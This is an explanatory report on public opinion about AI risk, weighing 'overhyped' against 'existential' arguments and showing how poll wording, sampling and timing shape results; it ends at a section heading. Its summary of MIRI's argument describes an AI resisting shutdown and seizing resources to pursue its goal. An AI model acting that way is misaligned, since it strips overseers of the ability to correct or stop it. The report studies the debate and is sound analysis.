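# Public opinion on whether AI risk is overhyped or existential, and the influence of popular books

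## The two views and what they disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required a human mind, such as translating a letter, writing a program or recognising a face. People began to talk about it every day after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Since then the public has heard two warnings about AI, often side by side. One is that AI is overhyped, meaning that its makers promise far more than it can do. The other is that AI may become so capable that it wipes out humanity. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) opens with a list of things people hear, including that AI is a bubble about to burst and that a coming superintelligence "will kill us all". Nearly a year later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a "twilight zone" in which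 many people find AI "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

The warning that AI risk is overhyped and the warning that it is existential are not opposites, though they can seem to be. Explaining why requires defining both terms first.

### The terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in *Existential Risk*, is wider and includes anything that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Most arguments about AI concern extinction alone. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the term for extinction. They also found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. A pandemic that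 killed a tenth of humanity, for example, would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive.

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on building one until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely. It lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, so a person could sign it without believing that superintelligence will kill anyone.

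AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna define hype by its purpose, as inflating something so that people feel they must buy or invest in it early or miss out. A scientist who sincerely overrates next year's model is spreading hype by the first definition. Bender and Hanna's definition covers only salesmanship, including by people who believe their own claims. Critics also call people who expect AI to cause catastrophe "doomers" and those who expect it to bring great benefit "boosters."

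### The case that AI could end humanity

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the starkest version of this case. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the group in 2000, under another name, to build safe advanced AI, but it now wants governments to halt advanced AI development. MIRI's *The Problem* starts by claiming that there is no reason for AI to stop improving when it reaches the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to beating any human player in three days.

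The next step in the argument is that a system able to finish long and difficult projects must keep getting round obstacles, and a system that does that reliably is, for practical purposes, pursuing a goal. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but which nobody can persuade to go easy. Developers have no dependable way to choose the goal. They use a training procedure that adjusts a modern AI system until its outputs look right, instead of writing the system line by line. MIRI expects this to produce rough stand-ins for the intended goal, much as natural selection favoured survival and offspring and left people with a taste for junk food. The last step is that a superintelligence would come into conflict with people, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to achieve it if nobody switched it off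 and if it controlled more resources, including the ones people live on.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act soon. Few people go that high. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. His differing figures suggest that these numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Experts also disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But the case for caution does not depend on a precise number. In 2023, Hinton and other senior researchers signed a one-sentence statement that gave no probability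 but called on the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The case that AI is overhyped

The simplest version of this view is that the products do not work. Bender and Hanna come close to saying this when they call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. They exempt well-tested tools such as spell-checkers, but argue in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* that companies oversell the rest and that trust in those claims leads to harm. Their account of what AI can do was easier to defend in late 2024, when they were writing, than it is now. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström cites this episode in *The overlooked divide in the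 AI debate* against critics who still dismiss such systems as glorified autocomplete.

A stronger version of the argument does not assume that AI is bad at anything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, can transform society, but at the pace of other technologies. Researchers build a model, a company turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a more capable model removes few of them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. On safety, they hold that people can keep control of AI through safeguards outside the system, without first learning how to give it the right goals. In a follow-up in their newsletter,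 also called AI as Normal Technology, they object to the label "AI skeptics" and say that their view could pass for sceptical only in Silicon Valley.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in that September 2025 follow-up that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. According to Häggström, Anthropic was arguing by June 2026 that the tipping point could arrive within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the obstacles they mean lie outside the AI itself, so self-improvement would not remove them. That answer is consistent, but it makes their argument depend mostly on those obstacles.

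### Four questions in one

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, boils the dispute down to a single question: is artificial intelligence normal? It is a good headline. But MIRI is arguing about what a superintelligence would do, Narayanan and Kapoor largely about how fast institutions change, and Bender and Hanna about who is selling what to whom. "Overhyped or serious" bundles at least four questions:

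1. How capable is AI, or how capable will it soon be?
2. Would capable AI be dangerous?
3. Who or what causes the harm?
4. Which harm deserves attention first?

Even the people who worry most about AI disagree about how capable it is. Häggström divides them into two groups. The first thinks AI is dangerous because it is too stupid, since it invents facts and makes biased decisions about loans and job applicants. The second, to which Häggström says he belongs, thinks it is dangerous because it is becoming too smart. Both groups distrust the AI companies and want far-reaching regulation. Häggström once hoped they could form an alliance, but he now doubts it can work.

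Whether capable AI would be dangerous depends partly on whether intelligence brings decent goals with it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) explains Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, including turning the planet into paperclips. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees. She told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values (quoted in Swoboda and colleagues).

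People also disagree about whether smaller AI failures will give warning of fatal ones. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects the smaller failures to come first, and presumes that people will learn from them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that nobody knows how fast the change will come. MIRI goes further, arguing that many of the important problems do not appear in weaker systems at all, so developers would first meet them when a mistake is already lethal. This may be the most important disagreement, because someone who agrees with Shah can accept nearly everything else in MIRI's argument and still expect humanity to survive.

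The two views also differ on the cause of the harm. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction: an AI system escapes human control and pursues its own ends, or people use AI to cause extinction, by accident or on purpose. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could just as easily propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. The second route requires no superintelligence, so a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still fear extinction. Bender and Hanna attribute the harm to institutions. Their examples include Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 because face-recognition software had matched him to footage of another man's theft.

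The question of which AI risks deserve attention first is only partly factual. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a small chance of extinction should take priority over wrongful arrests that are certain to happen. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think nobody has to choose between the two concerns, but many critics of extinction warnings think governments and newspapers do choose in practice.

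Narayanan and Kapoor give one reason against treating the questions separately. They regard their view and that of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of imminent superintelligence, as two complete worldviews, and warn that anyone who mixes them may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Yet they also say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Members of the public can also hold views that are inconsistent with each other.

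### Four readers

A hypothetical freelance translator thinks that AI products are oversold, that the companies behind them are dangerous, and that extinction from AI is science fiction. She has seen machine translation fail, and she knows of the case Bender and Hanna describe in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Her agency has cut her rates anyway. This is consistent with her view that the products are oversold, since an employer who believes the sales pitch can get rid of a translator whether or not the software is any good.

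A hospital administrator believes almost the reverse. He thinks AI is powerful, getting more so, and safe enough under ordinary rules and supervision. He worries about delay and the patients whom a slow health service fails in the meantime. He might enjoy Josh Tyrangiel's *AI for Good*, which Barrett (2026) calls a "glass-half-full account" in *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence*.

Axios gives examples of the other two, though the second is not an exact match. The first is a researcher at an AI company who spends all day with models the public has not seen and has come to think they could cure cancer or destroy humankind. Anthropic's head of alignment science, whose field is getting AI to do what people intend, also sees a serious danger. He said in September 2026 that he put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%. The second example is a mid-career manager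 who uses AI to search the web and tidy up his emails, and who doesn't see why people make so much of it. If he also believed that the systems of ten years from now will be nothing like today's and could well be lethal, he would find AI both overhyped and a threat to human survival.

Of the four imagined readers, the translator and the manager think AI is overhyped, while the manager and the researcher think it could wipe out humanity. The manager holds both views and the administrator neither, so all four combinations occur. If the views were opposite ends of one scale, nobody could hold both or reject both. A poll that made people choose between "overhyped" and "a threat to humanity" would record only half of the manager's opinion and offer the administrator no answer that fits. These examples show which combinations of belief are possible, but not how common each one is.

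### Popular books before and after ChatGPT

Books had presented both views to the public for half a century before ChatGPT. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a feel for context that no set of rules can capture. Joseph Weizenbaum worried more about what people would hand over to computers than about what computers could do. At MIT in the 1960s he had built ELIZA, a chatbot that turned users' remarks back into questions, and he was alarmed by how readily people credited it with a mind. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some decisions should stay with humans even if a machine could make them. By 1985, in a passage that *Melanie Mitchell on AI hype* reproduces, Mitchell was complaining that the press and salesmen had promised so much that real progress might look insignificant.

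The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed that machines would far surpass human ability, and he welcomed the prospect. He forecast 20,000 years' worth of technological progress in the twenty-first century and a "singularity" in 2045, when change would become too fast to comprehend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also expected such machines but warned that they might destroy us. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Burden and colleagues credit it with bringing the subject to a wider audience and say the publicity "may have contributed" to the research money that followed.

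After 2022, readers could check an author's claims about AI against a chatbot on their own phones, and publishers rushed to put out books for them. Reboot's *We read a lot of AI books so you don't have to* covers five that came out between May and October 2025, including *The AI Con* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says there were so many because "every camp needs a book right now".

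It is harder to say whether such books change anyone's mind. A University of Texas blog, Ethics Unwrapped (2025), offers one anecdote. Its writers had just finished *The AI Con* and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil*, and remarked that anyone fresh from those two might lean towards thinking AI a "worthless product". They were still perplexed, so they started a third book. Most people will never open any of the three. To show up in public opinion, a book's claim has to reach readers, then the much larger audience who only hear about it from a review, a podcast or a politician, and then the answers that audience gives pollsters, and it can fade or change its meaning at every stage.

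## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about human extinction in several ways. When respondents had to pick the most likely cause from a list, 4% picked AI. When they rated the chance of AI causing extinction within ten years, 9% called it at least moderately likely, and 22% said the same about the next fifty years. The same people gave all three answers in one online survey, so changes in the news or in who was surveyed cannot explain why the percentages differ.

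By September 2026, another pollster had reported 73%. Opinion had moved in the meantime, but much of the gap between 4% and 73% comes from the form of the question. An open question offers no answers to choose from, so it shows what comes to mind unprompted. Pollsters more often use a closed question, which names the risk and offers fixed answers.

### The open question

In June 2026 the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to say "in just a few words" what they considered the most important political issue. About a third said the economy, and 1% said climate. AI did not have its own category, so any answers that mentioned it were counted under "other", which made up 6%, or under a different category. For example, "AI taking our jobs" could easily have been counted under the economy.

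An open question measures what comes to mind when people are asked. It misses beliefs they hold but don't think of at that moment, so a low figure is weak evidence that people reject an idea. Open questions are better for tracking one population over time, as the Existential Risk Observatory does by repeating one about the causes of extinction.

### Choosing from a list

The polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three items from a list of possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%, a volcano or tsunami 15%, the death of the bees 11% and a zombie apocalypse 3%.

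Asking people to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list shows how they rank the dangers, but doesn't measure how likely they think each one is. Suppose a respondent who can pick three puts the chance of extinction at 30% from nuclear war, 25% from a pandemic, 20% from climate change and 15% from AI. She would leave AI out despite thinking it very dangerous. Another respondent might think extinction is nearly impossible but pick AI because it seems less implausible than other options. The number of picks allowed also affects the result. Rethink Priorities allowed one and 4% picked AI, while YouGov allowed three and 16% did, though the surveys were more than two years apart and some of the increase may reflect a real change in opinion.

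Asking people to choose from a list also lowers the share who report a feeling. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% selected "concerned". Less than two weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University had asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned, as Texas Scorecard reported. A scale makes everyone take a position, but people can skip a word on a list without thinking about it. YouGov's list also included "cautious", which 54% selected and which may have described some people's feelings better.

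### Rating how likely it is

A likelihood rating seems to get closer to what people believe, but the answer depends heavily on the period they have in mind. In the same month as Rethink Priorities' survey, YouGov asked about extinction from AI with no time limit, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities' figures were 9% for the next ten years and 22% for the next fifty. The two surveys used different answer scales, which may explain part of the gap between them, but Rethink Priorities used the same scale and respondents for both of its figures.

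A poll's headline figure also depends on which answers the headline writer counts. On 13–15 September 2026 the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. An editor could accurately print 17%, 37% or 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the largest figure and described seeing a risk as fear. Landymore (2026) used a stronger word in the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But respondents had rated a risk, and people can consider a risk moderate without being afraid of it.

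### Rating concern

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Only 11% were not concerned at all.

That wording is easy to agree with because it refers to future systems that only "could potentially" be a threat. YouGov used much firmer wording in early 2026, when it asked whether people were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-one per cent were very or somewhat concerned, even though the question covered all technologies, not just AI. Some of the 32-point difference may reflect a summer of alarming news about AI between the two polls. But the wording must account for much of it, because YouGov asked the same question about AI alone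 in April 2023 and got 46%.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take the word "concerned" as asking how probable an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very improbable could still say "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately how much people worried in daily life about the harm AI might do, and 72% said only a little or not at all. In the same month, nearly half of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race.

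A concern rating also doesn't measure whether people expect humans using AI or AI itself to do the killing. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% who were concerned may have been thinking of a terrorist or a government with a powerful tool rather than the loss of control that MIRI warns about.

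### Giving a number

Some pollsters ask for a probability, which avoids vague words such as "moderately" and "somewhat". In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was about 15%, and the most common was about 1%.

Ten invented answers, in percent, show how the most common answer, the median and the mean can differ: 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90. The most common answer is 1, the median is 15 and the mean is 26.3. The three highest answers account for 200 of the 263 points in the total. A reporter with these data could write that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction, or that the most common answer is one in a hundred. Rethink Priorities recommended publishing the whole distribution for this reason.

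Asking for a number also reveals small probabilities that verbal scales hide. Rethink Priorities estimated from its April survey that 66% of Americans would call extinction from AI "not at all likely", while it estimated from its June survey that only 13% would put the probability at exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, which explains part of the difference. But many people who say "not at all likely" probably mean a small probability rather than zero. The distinction matters because even a 1% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of precaution.

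Respondents may not use percentages as a statistician would. A "50" can mean an even chance or "no idea". Rethink Priorities warned that people may not grasp what different probabilities imply, and that the question's wording could easily sway them. In the same June survey, 59% agreed with the 2023 statement, signed by Hinton and other researchers, that called for treating the risk as a global priority, even though the most common estimate of that risk was around 1%. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge the other.

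### Ranking issues by importance

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Asking people to rate one issue at a time is a poor way to measure it, because they can call every issue important. Many did so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the environment and economic growth.

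Ranking questions make respondents choose between issues. In a spring 2026 survey that Gizmodo reported, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other over the previous year. Rankings can understate concern about an issue, whereas ratings can overstate it. An issue can become more important to nearly everyone and still rank near the bottom because people put rent, wages and hospital bills above it.

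### A quarter of voters who "don't care"

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) combines answers about how likely AI is to cause human extinction with answers about which issues matter most to voters. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said extinction from AI was likely, 6% listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

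| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Not likely, or no opinion | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who thought extinction likely, 2 in 27 (about 7%) put AI in their top two, compared with 4 in 73 (about 5%) among everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. Even at the top of that range, expecting AI to end humanity made little difference to how high a voter ranked AI. Most of those who ranked it highly did not expect extinction and presumably had another concern, such as jobs.

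Indifference is only one of several possible explanations. Another is that the belief is weak. Rethink Priorities worried that polls on this subject collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked. A voter who first considers extinction from AI when the question appears may think "likely, I suppose" and then forget about it. Poll results vary widely with the wording, as one would expect if many beliefs were this weak.

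A voter may also firmly believe that AI threatens human extinction but expect it decades from now, which makes it less pressing than this month's rent. The Argument's own interpretation is similar. Its director of political data, Lakshya Jain, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. They noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed. Jain compared the situation to abortion before 2022, when polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans.

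Helplessness can also keep people from naming AI as a top political issue. People tend to name issues they think politics can affect, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans see either party as better at handling AI. Someone who expects a catastrophe but sees nobody to vote for has little reason to name AI. The two-issue limit hides still more concern, because a voter who would have ranked AI third is counted the same as one who would have ranked it thirtieth.

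Careless answering probably explains only a small part of the 27%. If one respondent in ten clicked at random between "likely" and "not likely", that would account for about five points of the 27%, leaving more than twenty to explain. The real share of careless answers is probably lower. The Argument's *How our surveys work* says that Verasight, the firm that collects its responses, discards people who finish in less than 30% of the typical time or click through without reading. Those checks would not catch people who read each question and agree out of politeness, though that is closer to weak belief than to carelessness.

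That quarter of voters may believe only weakly that extinction will happen, or they may think it is far off. Both explanations fit the figures well, and the poll doesn't show which is right. A pollster could find out by going back to those voters and asking when they expect extinction, how sure they are, and whether they think any government could prevent it.

The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% come from different questions. The 27% are voters who thought extinction likely, while the 73% are adults who were at least somewhat concerned about a potential threat. The Argument also polled before the summer's AI incidents and Quinnipiac after them. Public First's poll helps separate the effect of wording from that of timing, because it took place in the same month as Quinnipiac's release and still found that only 37% saw at least a significant risk.

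### The same effect among AI researchers

Survey results from AI researchers also vary with the wording of the question. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

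In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Another version limited the period to the next hundred years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts its mean at 14.4%. Setting a deadline made a large difference to the public's answers but little to the researchers', perhaps because most of what the researchers feared could happen within a century.

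Karanam's article goes too far when it answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks misinformation is already damaging elections would reasonably name misinformation as the greater worry, and UCL's survey would not record the 5%. UCL also counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, while AI Impacts' question explicitly included disempowerment. Adding both to existential risk gives 8.4%, or somewhat less if any answer fell into two categories. That is still a small minority, but it is more than double the figure for existential risk alone.

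The opposite complaint is that AI Impacts' questions led researchers to the idea of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

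The results may also reflect a selection effect, in which people who choose to take part already differ from those who do not. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 answered, roughly one in seven. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that junior people and those keen to have their say are more likely to reply.

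Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. She also pointed to her own article on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. This is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't show that asking it has no effect on the answers. Respondents could write 0%, and half gave 5% or less, so the wording hardly forced anyone to express alarm. It may still have led some researchers to put a number on a risk they had never considered, and AI Impacts itself has found that sliders and text boxes produce different numbers.

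The wording of a question can change people's answers about AI. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities left out that phrase, offered more finely graded answers, and found that 48% did. When it asked about a pause in AI research, it also tried to reduce demand effects, which are shifts in answers that occur because respondents sense what the researcher wants to hear. YouGov had told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities referred to "some" leaders instead and mentioned that others disagreed. It found 51% support for a pause, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's versions.

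### Who gets asked

Even a well-worded question can still give a wrong answer if the respondents don't represent the population. Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from the population, but many online polls draw their respondents from opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American opinion on AI and leaves out opt-in polls. To explain why, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

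Roser's five surveys come from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers. The others used online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. Many other polls in this field recruit people differently. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers through the website Prolific, then modelled how answers varied with age, income, party and other characteristics to estimate what the whole population would say. The Argument's sample falls between random and opt-in recruitment, because Verasight recruits some people through random text messages and random addresses and others by targeting them online.

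Nearly every pollster then weights the answers, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. In YouGov's 2025 survey the heaviest weight was almost a hundred times the lightest. Weighting corrects the mix of respondents but makes the result less precise, and statisticians express the loss as a "design effect". For a result near 50%, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(design effect × 0.25 ÷ number of respondents).

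The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults with a design effect of 1.67. The margin of error is therefore about 3.5 points either way, the same as for a random sample of roughly 790 people. Public First's margin of 2.2 points for 2,064 people corresponds to a design effect of 1, so it makes no allowance for weighting. Neither margin includes errors from question wording, which have been many times larger in polls on extinction.

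Better sampling does not lower the extinction figures either. The highest, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac, one of the pollsters Roser trusts. His comparison does show that more Americans are negative than positive about AI across different wordings. All five surveys found this, though the size of the gap varied widely. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Roser cites only Quinnipiac's question on human survival, so his comparison does not show whether the 73% would hold under a different wording.

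## What the public believes, and how that has changed since 2021

Because answers depend so heavily on wording, following one pollster who repeats the same question is a better way to track opinion than comparing polls by different firms. Three American polling series make this possible for AI. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. YouGov first asked in 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. The Existential Risk Observatory, which hopes that public awareness will lead to regulation, has asked since December 2022 what could cause human extinction, without mentioning AI.

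General unease about AI jumped in 2023 and has barely risen since, but the share of people who think of AI when asked about extinction has kept growing.

### Concern and excitement

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June for its latest figures, published in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
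|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021, about twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. The ratio is now nearly six to one. Almost all of that change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT came into wide use. Concern rose 14 points between those surveys and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The ratio exaggerates the recent trend because when only a tenth of people are excited, a one-point drop in that share changes the ratio a lot.

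Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Pew found almost no change over roughly the same period. One possible reason is that Pew lets people answer "equally" and Quinnipiac does not. Someone with mixed feelings who has become slightly more negative may still choose "equally" in Pew's poll but change from "more good" to "more harm" in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's figure was 53% in September, so a summer of alarming news about AI had not made people more pessimistic about their own daily lives.

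The best evidence on short-term change comes from interviewing the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. The share of the full sample expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The survey did detect a real shift in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

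Annenberg's repeat interviews also help show whether people make up their answers on the spot. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 0 would mean the answers were unrelated and 1 that they lined up perfectly. That is fairly stable for a broad question about the next ten years. Annenberg did not run the same check on beliefs about extinction, which may be much less settled.

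Across its two surveys, Annenberg asked Americans how AI would affect 13 areas of life. In one of them, medical research, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 57% to 16%. Views were most negative on personal privacy, where 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one.

### More people think of AI when asked about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory asks American volunteers on Prolific to list the three events they consider most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts a person as aware of the risk from AI if any of the three mentions AI, robots or computers, but it treats "technology" as too vague to count. The table gives its five results and a margin of error for each change, assuming 300 people took part each time.

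| Survey | Named AI | Change | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | ±6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 points | ±7.2 |

For the last step the calculation is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points.

The true rise since December 2025 was therefore probably between 3 and 17 points. That range is enough to conclude that awareness rose, but not by how much. The rise over the whole series is much more certain, at 27 points, plus or minus about 6.

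The Observatory also suggests, "somewhat more speculatively", that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years. Awareness grew by about 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys, compared with 0.45 a month between the two before. But the margin of error on the difference between those rates is about 1.1 points a month, larger than the difference itself, so the samples of 300 are too small to show whether the speed-up is real.

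All these margins are calculated as if the volunteers were a random sample of the population, which they are not. If Prolific's members have always heard more about AI than the general public, the 34% is too high, but the trend can still be right. The trend would be misleading if the kind of person who signs up had changed since 2022. Only a very large change could produce a fivefold rise, though a smaller one could explain much of the rise from one survey to the next. The Observatory itself says that some participants plainly don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% is not very meaningful on its own.

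When the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that a person might know about the risk from AI and still rank three other dangers higher. The Observatory replied that hardly anyone has three other extinction threats in mind. This seems doubtful, since nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic would fill the three places. The limit of three could also affect the trend. As memories of Covid fade, some people may replace "pandemic" with AI without being more worried about AI. The Observatory also tried asking for a probability of extinction. Many people gave one, sometimes a high one, without seeing any danger from AI, but the Observatory says the trends from the two methods were usually similar.

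Concern about the end of the human race barely changed over three years in YouGov's closed question. In April 2023, 46% were concerned, compared with 45% of 1,099 adult citizens at the start of April 2026. Over almost the same period, the Observatory's figure at least doubled. Both results can be right, because many people in 2023 may already have been ready to call extinction from AI a concern when asked, and more of them may now think of it unprompted. If so, several years of warnings made the idea more familiar without making many more people worry about it, at least until the spring of 2026.

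Later polling shows a change, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The liberals' 19-point rise is unlikely to be sampling error alone. Even if each poll included only 250 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points after allowing for weighting. Concern in the whole population was the same in April 2026 as in 2023, so either most of the liberals' rise came after April or moderates had become less concerned in the meantime.

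### Party

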